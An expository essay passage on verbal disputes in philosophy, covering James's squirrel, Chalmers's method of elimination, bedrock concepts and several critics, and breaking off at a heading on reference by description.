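# Whether expert disagreements reduce to differences in how key terms are defined

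## What makes a disagreement verbal

A verbal dispute is an apparent disagreement about some subject that arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. The people in it agree on the relevant facts. Philosophers have long suspected that many scholarly disputes are verbal. Their usual example comes from William James's lecture *What Pragmatism Means* (1907).

William James returned from a walk in the mountains to find his camping party arguing fiercely about an imaginary squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man runs round the tree trying to see it. However fast he runs, the squirrel moves too, keeping the trunk between them. The man certainly goes round the tree, but the party was evenly split over whether he also goes round the squirrel, and both sides wanted James's vote.

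James told them that the answer depended on what they meant by "going round". The man goes round the squirrel if the phrase means being north of it, then east, south and west of it, and then north again. He does not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it, on its left and in front again, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. Everybody already agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so once the two meanings were separated, there was no fact left to dispute. Most of the party accepted this. One or two called it an evasion and protested that they had meant "just plain honest English 'round'", a complaint that has more merit than James allowed.

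### A few words about words

Sorting such cases takes some vocabulary from the philosophy of language. A term is a word or phrase, such as "fish". A definition is a form of words that states what the term means, say "a cold-blooded animal with gills and fins". A concept is the idea with which a person sorts things into fish and other things, and plenty of people have the concept without being able to produce a definition. A proposition is the claim that a speaker makes with a sentence, the thing that is true or false; an English speaker who says that snow is white and a French speaker who says so in French assert the same one. The extension of "fish" is the collection of all the things to which the word applies, every trout and herring included. The reference of a term is the thing or kind of thing in the world that it picks out, as distinct from the description that people give of it. (Causal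 theories of reference hold that a term can pick out its object even when the description is wrong.)

People who agree on a word's meaning can still disagree about its extension, the set of things it applies to. For example, two jurors can agree completely on what "murderer" means but disagree about whether the defendant is one because they disagree about what happened. *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans* (Kocurek, 2023) models a meaning as an "intension", a rule that gives the word's extension for each way the world might be. In this model, the jurors share an intension but disagree about which of those ways the world actually is.

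What a word means in a language can also differ from what a speaker means by it. Kocurek imagines Greta, a learner of English who thinks "grass" is the word for snow. When she says "Grass is white", she says something false in English but means something true.

### The reduction claim

The reduction claim is that many or most expert disagreements exist only because the parties give a key term different meanings. The weakest version, that some disagreements are like this, is hardly in doubt. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, remarks that even philosophers who believe in genuine philosophical problems would probably grant it. The strongest version, that all disagreements are like this, is hardly credible because a single counterexample refutes it, such as two physicists who predict different readings on the same dial. James did not go that far. He found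 it astonishing how many philosophical disputes "collapse into insignificance" when one looks for their practical consequences, but he also thought that a serious dispute would have such consequences.

The middle form, that most expert disagreements are verbal, is the one worth arguing about. It is a claim about a proportion, so a collection of good examples cannot establish it. The logical empiricist Rudolf Carnap came near to it. According to Chalmers in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Carnap held that many key disputes in philosophy and elsewhere are verbal, and tried to dissolve the mind–body problem and the problem of the external world on those grounds. Kocurek lists similar later diagnoses by Eli Hirsch, on whether objects have parts in time, and Alan Sidelle, on free will, knowledge and moral luck. Chalmers thinks that more disputes are substantive than Carnap did, meaning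 that they concern the subject itself and remain when the parties agree on the meanings of their words. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), he still finds verbal disputes throughout the literature on questions of the form "What is X?", where X is something like knowledge, causation or life, but he says each of these debates has substantive elements too. These are all expert judgements about philosophy, and none of them is based on a count of disputes.

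Applied to a particular dispute, the reduction claim needs three premises:

1. The parties mean different things by a key term.
2. The dispute exists wholly because of that difference.
3. Nothing that matters remains once the meanings are fixed.

Evidence for a difference in meaning comes from how people use the word, above all from how they sort particular cases, and not directly from the definitions they print. Cohnitz imagines two people who share the ordinary concept of a bachelor but have theorised badly about it. One believes that "bachelor" means any man, the other that it means any unmarried person. By discussing cases, they could both arrive at "unmarried man", which is what each already meant by the word. Experts who open their papers with different definitions may likewise have rival theories of one shared concept.

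To claim that the dispute exists wholly because the parties use a word differently is to explain the dispute, and the explanation needs evidence about whether they would still disagree if they used the word alike. One way to find out is the elimination test, which bars the disputed word and looks for a disagreement that the parties can still state. Whether anything that matters remains depends on the purposes the word serves, so studying usage will not settle it. James looked for practical consequences, while a lawyer would look at the statute.

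### Four definitions of a verbal dispute

The obvious way to define a verbal dispute is through the parties' definitions. On this account, a dispute over a sentence S is verbal if S is equivalent by definition to one sentence, S1, for the first party and to another, S2, for the second, and they agree about whether S1 is true and about whether S2 is true. James's campers fit this well, since S1 is about compass points and S2 is about the squirrel's front and back. The equivalence must hold by definition, as the case of two detectives shows. One might think that the butler is guilty if and only if he had the key, and the other that he is guilty if and only if he had a motive. Even if they agreed that he had the key and no motive, their disagreement about whether he did it would be real.

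Chalmers accepts that a dispute which meets this condition is verbal, provided that the agreement over S1 and S2 is not itself an accident of wording. But he argues that some verbal disputes do not meet it, and gives an example from *Moby-Dick*. The narrator, Ishmael, declares that the whale is a fish, though he also reports from Linnaeus, the founder of modern biological classification, that whales have lungs and warm blood and that other fish have neither. He and Linnaeus agree about the anatomy but differ over whether "fish" should follow an animal's outward character or its inner biology, which looks like a difference over a word. But they could disagree in this way without either having a definition of "fish", and without definitions there is no S1 or S2 to compare.

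A second account uses propositions instead of definitions. It might do better, since a person can express a proposition without being able to define any terms. On this account, a dispute over a sentence S is verbal when S expresses a proposition p for the first party and a different proposition q for the second, the first party asserts p and the second denies q, and both accept that p is true and q is false.

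Chalmers supposes that both sides use "go round" to mean whatever English speakers mean by it, and that English speakers mean exactly one thing. This is more or less what James's hotter disputants asked for with "plain honest English." One side then asserts the same proposition that the other denies, so one of them is right, and the definition in terms of propositions does not count their dispute as verbal. Yet they agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel, and disagree only because one side is misinformed about English.

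Cohnitz uses a more everyday example from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Fozzy, an American, says more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido, whose first language is German, says there are far fewer, because he takes "billion" to mean a million million, as *Billion* does in German. Guido intends to speak ordinary English, so he has contradicted Fozzy and is wrong, but the two do not disagree about the world's population.

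Someone could insist that such disputes are not verbal, because the parties contradict each other. Chalmers sees no point in a verbal dispute over "verbal dispute" and offers in a footnote to call these cases "schmerbal" instead. He calls disputes that fit the definition in terms of propositions "narrowly" verbal and the larger class "broadly" verbal. The larger class is the one that bears on the reduction claim, because experts mostly intend to use a term as their field does and can be wrong about what that use is.

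Hirsch designed his criterion with deference in mind. He imagines one community where everyone talks like the first party and another where everyone talks like the second. The dispute is verbal if, when both languages are interpreted correctly, the two parties would agree that each speaks the truth in their own language. By this criterion, the deferential campers' dispute is verbal. If each camper lived among people who shared their usage, deference would give "go round" a different meaning in each community, and each camper's sentence would be true.

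Hirsch's criterion does not handle mistakes about a word that have nothing to do with deference. Suppose that Sue said something false which she did not believe to be false. A says that Sue did not lie. B, thinking that any false statement is a lie, says that she did, but withdraws the charge after a minute's thought. Chalmers argues that B had the ordinary concept of a lie all along and had not reflected on it enough. B's original sentence would mean the same in a community of people just like B, and would still be false there. Hirsch's criterion therefore counts the dispute as substantive, even though A and B agree about what Sue said, what she believed and how bad it was, and differ only over whether to apply the word "lie".

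On Chalmers's own definition, a dispute over S is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some term in S and the dispute arises wholly in virtue of that disagreement. By this definition, the disputes in the cases of the whale, the deferential campers and Sue's false statement are all verbal. The parties need not be able to put their beliefs about meaning into words. Those beliefs may also concern what a word means on one occasion, as when one speaker calls a basketball player "tall", meaning tall for an academic, and another denies that he is "tall", meaning tall for a basketball player. "In virtue of" has to mean more than "caused by". If a quarrel over a word makes two colleagues hate each other, and hatred then makes them contradict each other about everything, their later disputes are not verbal on this definition.

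However, beliefs about meaning may not come first in the explanation. Speakers may have no such beliefs. Cohnitz cites research by Martin Doherty and Josef Perner on young children, who use words competently some time before they can make judgements about words. Or speakers may have beliefs about meaning that depend on their other beliefs, so that two people disagree about what "go round" means because they disagree about whether this man is going round this squirrel. Cohnitz also worries that, on many views of the mind, the content of Guido's beliefs depends on his community just as the meaning of his words does. Guido would then believe, correctly, that the English sentence "there are more than seven billion people" means that there are more than seven billion people, and it would be hard to say what he and Fozzy believe differently about its meaning.

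Chalmers concedes that he does not know whether the objection about priority is right. He falls back on a counterfactual: if the parties agreed about the meaning of the term, then, being reasonable, they would agree about S. He admits that this has exceptions too, since agreeing about a word might make people so co-operative that they give way on the facts. He ends by treating his definition as a pointer to a familiar phenomenon, which he identifies largely through clear cases. Others leave beliefs about meaning out of their definitions. Cohnitz appeals to the meanings that speakers actually attach to a word, as shown by how they would classify cases after ideal reflection. Vermeulen, in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness* (2018), appeals to what each party means by the disputed sentence on the occasion.

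The objection seems to have limited force for disputes among experts, because most researchers, unlike small children, have beliefs about what their technical terms mean. It is still a reason to be careful about evidence, since a researcher's stated belief about a term can differ from how they actually use it, as the two bachelor theorists show. Kocurek, writing on "metadisputes" (disputes over whether some dispute is verbal), also argues that no diagnostic test works in every case and that there may sometimes be no fact of the matter.

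### Wholly, partly and merely verbal

Many disputes are partly verbal. They arise both from a difference over a word's meaning and from a difference over the subject. To distinguish these from wholly verbal and wholly factual disputes, Kocurek keeps each party's beliefs about the world fixed, has one party adopt the other's meaning, and checks whether they still disagree. He then repeats the test with the roles reversed. If the disagreement disappears both times, it is wholly verbal. If it survives both times, it is wholly factual, and if it survives only once, it is partly verbal.

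Two doctors might disagree about whether a cancer drug "works". Dr Adams says it does, meaning that it shrinks tumours. Dr Brown says it does not, meaning that it fails to lengthen life. If both believe that the drug shrinks tumours without lengthening life, their disagreement is verbal, because it would disappear if either adopted the other's meaning. If Adams instead believes that the drug does both, the disagreement is partly verbal, because it would disappear if Brown adopted Adams's meaning but remain if Adams adopted Brown's.

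Suppose that Adams thinks the drug does both things and Brown thinks it does neither. They mean different things by "works", but swapping meanings would not change either's answer. On Kocurek's account, this disagreement is wholly factual. Chalmers would call it partly verbal, since for him two meanings plus a real disagreement over at least one of the claims is enough. It is not a verbal dispute on either account. A difference in definitions alone is therefore weak evidence for the reduction claim. Diagnosing a verbal dispute also requires knowing what each expert believes under the other's definition.

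A wholly verbal dispute can still matter. Once everybody agrees on who did what and with what intention, whether a killing counts as murder may be a question about a word, but a court must still decide what "murder" covers, and the defendant's liberty depends on the answer. The same problem arises with contracts, promises and tax law. Kocurek notes that New York, which taxes sandwiches at nearly 9%, officially counts burritos as sandwiches, and a person can object to this without having any false beliefs about burritos. Calling an act "torture" or "terrorism" also passes judgment on it, and changes how people regard it. Chalmers calls a dispute "merely verbal" only when nothing important to the subject depends on how the word is used.

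Kocurek uses "merely verbal dispute" differently, for a dispute that rests on a misunderstanding, as when one person says that Bancroft went to the bank, meaning the financial kind, and another denies it, meaning the river bank. People who argue over burritos while knowing how each other uses the word are having a wholly verbal dispute without any such misunderstanding. *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, a University of St Andrews thesis, likewise separates "talking past each other" from "not really disagreeing" and argues that each can occur without the other. The claim that expert disagreements reduce to differences in definition needs Chalmers's sense, because clearing up a misunderstanding does not show that nothing important was at stake.

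Showing that a dispute is verbal also does not show that the parties were asking idle questions. Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, distinguishes the two faults using examples from the metaphysician Theodore Sider. If two people dispute whether geese live by "the bank", one meaning the river and the other the building, they are talking past each other, but each still has a perfectly good question about geese. "Is the pope a bachelor?" seems to be an empty question, because "unmarried man" and "unmarried man who is eligible to marry" fit our use of "bachelor" about equally well, and the answer is yes on the first definition and no on the second. (The answer to "Was Kant a bachelor?" is yes on both.) Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the particular people having it. Chalmers makes the same point about the squirrel: people who disagree over whether the animal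 on the trunk is a squirrel or a mouse can have a substantive dispute over "the man goes round the squirrel". Researchers in two programmes might likewise talk past each other while each programme pursues a question worth funding.

### What the diagnosis commits one to

According to Cohnitz, calling a dispute "merely verbal" implies that there is no point in continuing it, even though it seems substantial to the parties. Continuing is pointless because the parties use or interpret some piece of language differently and so fail to communicate. On the usual view, which some philosophers contest, the parties also have not noticed this difference and could easily resolve the dispute by introducing a separate term for each meaning.

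"You cannot talk past one another and know it," Cohnitz writes, so experts who keep arguing after distinguishing the senses of their key term are not having a merely verbal dispute in his sense. Knoll similarly observes that philosophers choose their words with some care, so anyone who accuses them of missing an ambiguity has a heavy burden of proof. The parties themselves must also think they disagree. Some historians think that Carnap and W. V. Quine agreed about how to find out what exists, and that Quine was merely happier to call this "ontology". If both men knew this, Cohnitz says, only their readers were confused.

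Cohnitz also allows for differences in meaning that new terms cannot resolve. He adapts an example of Chalmers's in which two apples lie on a table. Humans count two objects. Martians, for whom any combination of objects is a further object, count three. They could try to settle the matter by agreeing to speak of two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". But if each species has its own basic concept of existence, the human may still insist that there are really only two things on the table, and the Martian that there are really three. Cohnitz calls this a deep conceptual disagreement. He thinks the two are still talking past each other, but he does not call the dispute merely verbal, because no change of terminology resolves it. He grants that it would take independent evidence to show that a real dispute is of this kind, and he does not supply any.

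### Verbal agreement

Differences in meaning can also hide a disagreement. In a verbal agreement, two people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context* (Koch 2025) opens with two prime ministers who agree that developments in a third country demand "a strong signal", though one has economic benefits in mind and the other sanctions. On Koch's definition, a speaker asserts one proposition and the hearer takes the speaker to assert another. The hearer believes that other proposition but not the one actually asserted. In the stronger version, the hearer believes that the asserted proposition is false.

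Koch thinks that merely verbal agreements may be as common as merely verbal disputes, though he has no figures, and he argues that they are harder to catch. People who think they disagree about a joint project stop to discuss it, which gives them a fair chance of finding the ambiguity, while people who think they agree go ahead with the project. If two researchers agree to "biweekly" meetings, but one means twice a week and the other means every second week, they will learn of the problem when one of them misses a meeting.

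When a field fixes the meaning of a key term, some disputes may disappear, but some experts who seemed to agree may turn out to disagree. This makes it harder to measure how far expert disagreements come down to definitions, because a study that surveys only experts who already disagree will detect the first effect and miss the second.

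## Testing a dispute by barring the disputed word

Asking people to define their key term is a poor way to find out whether their dispute is verbal, because they often cannot define it, or they give a definition that does not match how they use it. In the elimination test, they must do without the word instead. Chalmers, who calls this the "method of elimination", would ask the parties whether they can state their disagreement, or some part of it, in other terms.

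### The procedure

Written out in full, the test of a dispute over a sentence S has four steps:

1. Bar the suspect word. The parties may neither use it nor mention it, and they also give up any words that both sides accept as its synonyms.
2. Look for a new sentence, in the vocabulary that remains, which one party accepts and the other rejects.
3. Check that the disagreement over the new sentence is part of the original one. Settling it should at least partly settle the dispute over S, and not merely by settling what the barred word means.
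4. Check that the new disagreement is not itself verbal. If this is unclear, bar the suspect words in the new sentence and start again.

If the parties find a sentence that passes the test, their original dispute was not wholly verbal. If no such sentence exists, the dispute was wholly verbal, unless the barred word expresses a concept too basic to restate in other words.

People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet will find it harder to state a disagreement without the word "planet", because they may agree about Pluto's size, its orbit and everything else in the sky.

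The third step needs the most care. Chalmers offers a rough counterfactual rule: if reasonable parties came to agree that the new sentence was true, they would agree that S was true, and if they came to agree that it was false, they would agree that S was false. The new sentence need not be a translation of S. On its own, this rule allows too many sentences. Suppose two people accept the president of the astronomical society as the authority on what "planet" means. They know what a certain astronomer says about Pluto but disagree about whether she is the president. Finding out would settle their dispute about Pluto, but only by telling them how to use a word, so Chalmers excludes such cases.

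Even then, the rule sometimes picks out a real disagreement related to a dispute that is itself wholly verbal. In the earlier example, Dr Adams and Dr Brown have a verbal dispute about whether a cancer drug "works", by which Adams means that it shrinks tumours and Brown means that it lengthens life. Suppose they also disagree about whether the drug kills the cells from which a tumour regrows. Adams thinks it does, and would stop believing that the drug shrinks tumours if this proved wrong. Brown thinks it does not, and would expect patients to live longer if it did. Settling this question either way would lead them to agree on whether the drug "works", though they would still mean different things by the word.

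Chalmers describes the structure of such cases in a footnote. He expects them to be uncommon because the parties have to disagree about both the extra fact and what it is evidence for. He also thinks they do little harm in practice, since Adams and Brown would still have found something worth arguing about.

### Splitting the word in two

The test has a variant for questions of the form "What is X?", which Chalmers calls the "subscript gambit". When two parties give different answers, they stop using the word X and introduce X1 for whatever fits the first answer and X2 for whatever fits the second. They then look for a disagreement about X1 or X2 whose resolution would at least partly settle the original dispute.

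Physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical, is an example. Janice Dowell has defended a version on which the properties described by a completed physics fix everything else, even if some of those properties turn out to be mental. Jessica Wilson's version adds that the properties must not be mental. A 2005 conference talk by Chalmers, "65,536 Definitions of Physicalism", was partly about their dispute. Dowell's thesis can be called physicalism1 and Wilson's physicalism2. If a completed physics included some mental properties, physicalism1 could be true while physicalism2 was false, and the two philosophers have no obvious reason to disagree about that.

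They might still disagree about which thesis is more important, or about which one people in a certain debate have in mind. Chalmers is not sure that settling these questions would settle the original dispute. If it would, he thinks the parties should argue about them openly, as questions of value or sociology. (Some philosophers insist that there is a further fact about which thesis really is physicalism, a reply that depends on how words get their reference.)

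The gambit also works on disputes about when a belief is justified. One party says a belief is justified if it rests on evidence available to the believer, and the other says it is justified if it was produced by a method that tends to yield true beliefs. Some pairs will agree that the first kind of belief goes with having good reasons and the second with getting things right, and will then have nothing left to argue about, but other pairs will still disagree.

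### Free will, with two pairs of philosophers

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including what people choose. Compatibilists say free will is compatible with determinism, and incompatibilists deny this. Chalmers thinks the elimination test can give opposite results in this dispute for different pairs of philosophers, and a footnote suggests a pair for each result.

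P. F. Strawson and his son Galen still have a real dispute when the words "free will", "free" and "freely" are barred. The father argued in 1962 that people hold each other responsible through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and that determinism would give them no reason to abandon these attitudes. The son argued in 1986 that nobody can be truly responsible for what they do, because nobody is the ultimate source of their own character. Without the barred words, they can still disagree over the sentence "Moral responsibility is incompatible with determinism". If the father came to accept that sentence, he would have little reason to go on calling free will compatible with determinism, and if the son came to reject it, he would lose his main reason for calling the two incompatible. Neither would have changed his mind about what a word means, so the dispute over moral responsibility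 is part of their original dispute over free will.

The fourth step is to ask whether "moral responsibility" is causing the same trouble as "free will" did. Without that phrase, the Strawsons could disagree about whether someone can deserve punishment for an act that was inevitable before that person was born. But "deserve" is so close in meaning to "morally responsible" that this is hardly progress. Chalmers suggests that philosophers like these cannot restate their disagreement in terms more basic than moral responsibility.

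The other pair is J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom. Smart defended praise and blame in 1961 largely as ways of influencing how people behave. In *Living without Free Will* (2001), Pereboom argued that nobody deserves blame in the sense that would justify retribution, but he kept a good deal of ordinary moral practice. If we bar "free will" again and give them the same sentence about moral responsibility, they would first want to know how much responsibility it refers to. Both could accept that determinism is compatible with enough responsibility to make sense of criticising people and trying to reform them, but rules out the higher degree at which wrongdoers deserve to suffer. If they agree in this way about every related sentence, the only remaining dispute is whether the phrase "free will" requires the higher degree.

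Replacing "freedom" with subscripted terms gives the same results. Let freedom1 be the ability to do what one wants, and freedom2 the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. The Strawsons can still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom2. Smart and Pereboom can agree that freedom1 has some value and brings a weaker kind of responsibility, and that freedom2 would be much more valuable if anyone had it.

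Chalmers says only that these diagnoses "might" fit the four philosophers, and he does not go through their texts to check. He also mentions pairs whose disagreement has to be stated in a different sentence. John Fischer and Peter van Inwagen, for example, disagree about whether a person in a deterministic world could have done otherwise. Some philosophers, perhaps followers of Kant, may take "free" itself to be too basic to restate.

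As with the squirrel, the verdict applies only to a dispute between two particular people, so nobody can say whether "the free will debate" as a whole is verbal. This complicates the reduction claim, because it can't be tested by marking each famous question "verbal" or "substantive".

### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, recommends much the same exercise in *Taboo Your Words* (2008). The name comes from a party game in which a player gets a partner to guess a word without saying it or any of five related words. His main example is an old puzzle about a tree that falls in a deserted forest. Albert says it makes a sound and Barry says it does not. When neither may say "sound", Albert says the fall generates acoustic vibrations and Barry says it generates no auditory experiences. Each can accept the other's claim. If they then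 argued about "acoustic vibrations", they could replace that phrase too, with "pressure waves in a material medium".

Another of his posts, *Disputing Definitions*, describes the same quarrel. The two men insult each other and consult dictionaries, where each finds a definition in his favour. In another scene, a time traveller visits them before the quarrel begins and asks how "sound" ought to be defined. Albert does not see why it would matter, and Barry suggests flipping a coin. Asking whether people cared about a definition before they took sides is a useful check in itself, because if they did not, they probably had no deeper reason for defending it.

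Yudkowsky gives as much attention to disagreements that a shared word conceals. In *Taboo Your Words*, he guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would say yes if asked whether there will be artificial intelligence in thirty years. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using words like "computers" or "think", they might find that their expectations conflicted considerably. Koch describes this kind of verbal agreement. The same exercise exposes it, even though nobody in the group had suspected a dispute.

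Yudkowsky's method differs from Chalmers's in what may replace the barred word. Yudkowsky warns against inventing a new word and wants the speakers to describe outward observations and inner mechanisms instead, whereas Chalmers's subscript variant consists of inventing new words. (Yudkowsky is less strict in *Disputing Definitions*, where Albert and Barry may call their two meanings "alberzle" and "bargulum".) Yudkowsky also wants the parties to keep track of some testable proposition that the argument is about. Chalmers doesn't require this, so his test can count a dispute as substantive when two people expect to observe exactly the same things but disagree about what someone ought to do.

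The number of words barred also matters. For arguments about free will, Yudkowsky advises giving up "choose", "act", "decide", "determined" and "responsible" too. Without "responsible", the Strawsons could no longer use the sentence that showed their dispute to be real. If they could find no other way to put it, they might wrongly conclude that they had been arguing about a phrase. Yudkowsky's longer list suits his purpose, which is to get people to describe what they think happens when somebody makes a choice. For deciding whether a dispute is verbal, it is safer to bar as few words as possible at first and add others only when they are suspected of causing the dispute.

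At the end of *Disputing Definitions*, Yudkowsky writes that the remedy destroys "a substantial fraction" of disputes over categories, but not all of them. He does not say how large the fraction is or how he knows.

### When the words run out

Suppose a language had only one predicate, "tall", and two of its speakers disagreed about whether somebody was tall. If the word were barred, they could not state their disagreement, but that would not show that they agreed about the person. Chalmers calls this "vocabulary exhaustion", and it is the main exception to the rule that a dispute is verbal if nobody can restate it without the disputed word.

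The same thing can happen in English, even though it has many predicates. Suppose a Kantian thinks an act is right if it conforms to certain duties, and a consequentialist thinks it is right if it has the best consequences. They give up "right" and call acts of the first kind right1 and acts of the second kind right2. They can still disagree about whether people ought to do right1 acts or right2 acts. But "ought" is more or less a synonym of "right" here, so they give it up too. Once they have given up every moral word, they may agree about all the non-moral properties of every act and be unable to state any disagreement. Yet it seems wrong to conclude that they were only arguing about words. A dispute about whether mice are conscious becomes impossible to state in a similar way, since "have experiences" and "there is something it is like to be a mouse" only restate the claim that they are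 conscious. So does a dispute about whether anything exists besides particles.

Chalmers calls these "bedrock disputes". A dispute is bedrock with respect to an expression if it is substantive and no dispute that avoids the expression and its relatives underlies it. A bedrock concept is one that such an expression conveys. He offers a tentative list:

- conscious experience and its particular qualities
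- certain moral and epistemic "oughts"
- some logical and mathematical concepts, such as negation and existence
- laws of nature and necessity
- "I" and "now"
- possibly explanation, because so many philosophical disputes turn into disputes about what explains what

The paper also lists location and order in time as candidates, but Chalmers says in his lecture slides that he would leave them out. Restall (2015) makes a related claim about logic in *Merely Verbal Disputes and Coordinating on Logical Constants*. He argues that once speakers use "and", "not" and the quantifiers to coordinate in dialogue, they may, in a sense, be unable to have a merely verbal dispute about those terms.

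The argument for bedrock concepts starts from the judgement that the Kantian and the consequentialist really disagree. If they do, and they cannot restate their disagreement in other terms, then at least one moral concept must be bedrock. A concept is a good candidate if it keeps turning up in analyses of other concepts but is hard to analyse itself. Philosophers can also use an open-question argument. If somebody can know all the non-moral facts about an act and still sensibly wonder whether it is right, then "right" is hard to eliminate. Chalmers calls all these methods fallible, partly because there may be a restatement that nobody has thought of yet.

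Chalmers says the claim that a disputed word is bedrock is only rarely plausible, though anyone losing an argument could make it. If two people agree on everything they can say about a vehicle without using "car" or a related word, and still disagree about whether it is a car, they are surely disagreeing about the word. He thinks the same of "physicalism". Once the parties agree about physicalism1 and physicalism2, nothing else in the subject seems to depend on which of them gets the name. With "ought", however, what to do does seem to depend on the choice.

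The idea of bedrock also depends on some disputes being more basic than others. A dispute about whether mice have visual experience seems to rest on a dispute about whether they are conscious, not the reverse. A holist would deny this, saying that our concepts form a web in which one can start or stop anywhere. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument against this view, but he points out that a holist can still accept that certain disputes can't be stated without whole families of words, such as moral words. That may be enough for the test, because if the parties fall silent only after barring a whole family of words, their silence is poor evidence that they agree.

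A more serious difficulty is that philosophers disagree about which concepts are bedrock. Daniel Dennett argues that once we have settled what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. Chalmers thinks a substantive question remains. Suppose two people agree about everything a mouse or an AI system can do and still disagree about whether it is conscious. Dennett would presumably call their dispute verbal, while Chalmers would call it bedrock, and the elimination test cannot settle which of them is right. Similarly, a moral subjectivist may think that the Kantian and the consequentialist are talking about different people's preferences, so their dispute is verbal after all.

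Interpreting people charitably does not help either. Hirsch recommends interpreting speakers so that they don't come out badly wrong. By that standard, if well-informed people in one community say that only humans are conscious and equally well-informed people in another say that flies are, the two communities probably mean different things by "conscious". Chalmers replies that if consciousness is a bedrock concept, both communities may well share it, and one of them may be badly wrong.

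Chalmers concludes that applying the test repeatedly would leave philosophers with disputes that involve bedrock concepts and disputes about which concepts are bedrock. He says both kinds are as hard as any in philosophy.

### A circle in the test

To pass the test, the parties must find a sentence over which they disagree *non-verbally*, but someone who could always tell whether a disagreement was verbal would not need the test. Chalmers accepts this and says he is offering neither a definition of a verbal dispute nor a mechanical procedure for finding one. The test uses clear cases to help with unclear ones. A person might be unsure whether a dispute over the word "murderer" is verbal, but have little doubt that a dispute over whether one man stabbed another is not verbal.

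This seems a fair defence as long as restating a dispute leads to clearer cases, but sometimes it does not. The parties may even disagree about which words are synonyms, and so about which words to bar. If a compatibilist says that "could have done otherwise" just means "free", and an incompatibilist denies it, they cannot agree on how to run the test.

A better procedure might still require judgement. *A Puzzle About Disputes and Disagreements* (2015) examines how to tell whether a speaker who asserts a sentence and another who denies it genuinely disagree or merely use different concepts. The paper distinguishes "basic" claims from "interesting" ones and sets out four principles for deciding, which are each plausible but incompatible together. Its example is whether Sarai lied in Genesis 12, where Abram has her pass as his sister.

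### Two criticisms

In *Merely Verbal Disputes*, Jenkins (2013) criticizes earlier accounts and proposes a new one. On her definition, which Miller quotes, two people who sincerely appear to disagree are having a merely verbal dispute if they do not disagree over its subject matter and only seem to because they use some relevant part of language differently. This creates a problem for the elimination test when the subject matter is itself a word. Suppose two editors argue about whether "literally" may be used to mean "figuratively". If they can neither use nor mention the word, they have nothing left to disagree about, so the test counts their dispute as wholly verbal. But they do disagree about the subject matter, so the dispute is not merely verbal on Jenkins's definition.

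The best reply is to accept this and limit what the test is used for. Chalmers allows that a wholly verbal dispute need not be *merely* verbal, and he says that his method needs qualifying for some disputes within linguistics. The test can find wholly verbal disputes, but it can't show whether they are also merely verbal, because that depends on what the parties care about.

The subject matter of a dispute can also be hard to identify. Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, describes two people, Aidan and Evan, at opposite ends of a long pub table. Aidan says that Bernie Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote. Evan overhears and says it was 69.8%, and they argue. Both are right, because Aidan is talking about the Alaskan primary and Evan about the Hawaiian one. Miller objects that Jenkins lets the subject matter of a dispute shift with context but gives no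 principled way to identify it, and that Chalmers wants disputes assessed in context but gives no way to pick out the right context.

The elimination test can settle the pub dispute if someone thinks to bar "the election". Aidan and Evan will then have to say "the Alaskan primary" and "the Hawaiian primary", and the argument will be over. If they bar "won" or "vote" instead, they will keep contradicting each other. The test therefore requires a good guess about which expression is causing the dispute, which may be hard when nobody thinks of that expression as technical.

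Balcerak Jackson (2014), in *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness*, argues that a dispute's being merely verbal does not show that there is no substantive question to answer. In his view, a merely verbal dispute is a defect in a conversation, in which the parties differ over which question they are immediately discussing. Each party's question may still be a good one, as in Knoll's example of the geese. Some philosophers nevertheless infer that there is no substantive question about whether mental properties are identical to properties of the brain, because they consider that dispute merely verbal. He thinks this inference is tempting because people confuse mere verbalness with other faults, including the indeterminacy that makes it hard to say whether the pope is a bachelor.

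He seems to be right about the inference, but the elimination test does not depend on it. Once Smart and Pereboom stop arguing about "free will", they still face the question of whether anybody deserves to suffer for what they have done. They happen to agree on the answer, but that does not make the question empty, and they could both be wrong. Chalmers dismisses only the leftover question of which of two things really deserves the name. But he also calls the diagnosis of verbal disputes a potential "universal acid", and a reader who takes the phrase too seriously might think that the diagnosis eliminates the underlying questions as well as the disputes.

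### What a result licenses

If the parties find a sentence that they dispute non-verbally, Chalmers calls this "strong evidence" that the original dispute had substantive elements. They should probably then argue about that sentence, which is likely to be clearer than the one they started with. Finding it doesn't show that the original dispute had no verbal elements, since the Strawsons could disagree about responsibility and also mean different things by "free will". Nor does it show that the dispute is worth having. Whether the first 10<sup>100</sup> digits of pi contain an odd or an even number of odd digits is a substantive question, but hardly anybody should spend time on it.

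If the parties find no disagreement that they can state without the barred word, that is weaker evidence than finding one, because it depends on how well they looked. They may have missed a restatement or barred the wrong word, or the concept may be bedrock, too basic to restate in other terms. If they can rule these out, they can justifiably say that their own dispute was wholly verbal, but not that other people's disputes over the same sentence are. They can then drop their dispute, or argue openly about how to use the word if something depends on that.

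The reduction claim is harder to establish for a given dispute than to refute. One sentence that avoids the disputed word and that the parties still disagree about is enough to show that the dispute is not wholly verbal, but showing that it is wholly verbal requires a thorough search by people who know the subject. A critic who calls a dispute verbal should therefore be able to list the restatements the parties tried and explain why none of them worked.

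## How different definitions can pick out the same thing

Critics can skip the elimination test and argue more quickly that a dispute is verbal. They point out that the two sides define the key term differently and conclude that the sides are talking about different things. W. V. Quine argued this way about logicians who reject classical logic. He thought they must mean something else by words like "not", so a logician who tries to deny classical doctrine "only changes the subject". *Denying the Doctrine and Changing the Subject* argues that Quine was wrong and that his remark reflects a mistaken view of what it is to understand somebody.

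Whether the critic's conclusion follows depends on how words get their reference.

### Reference by description

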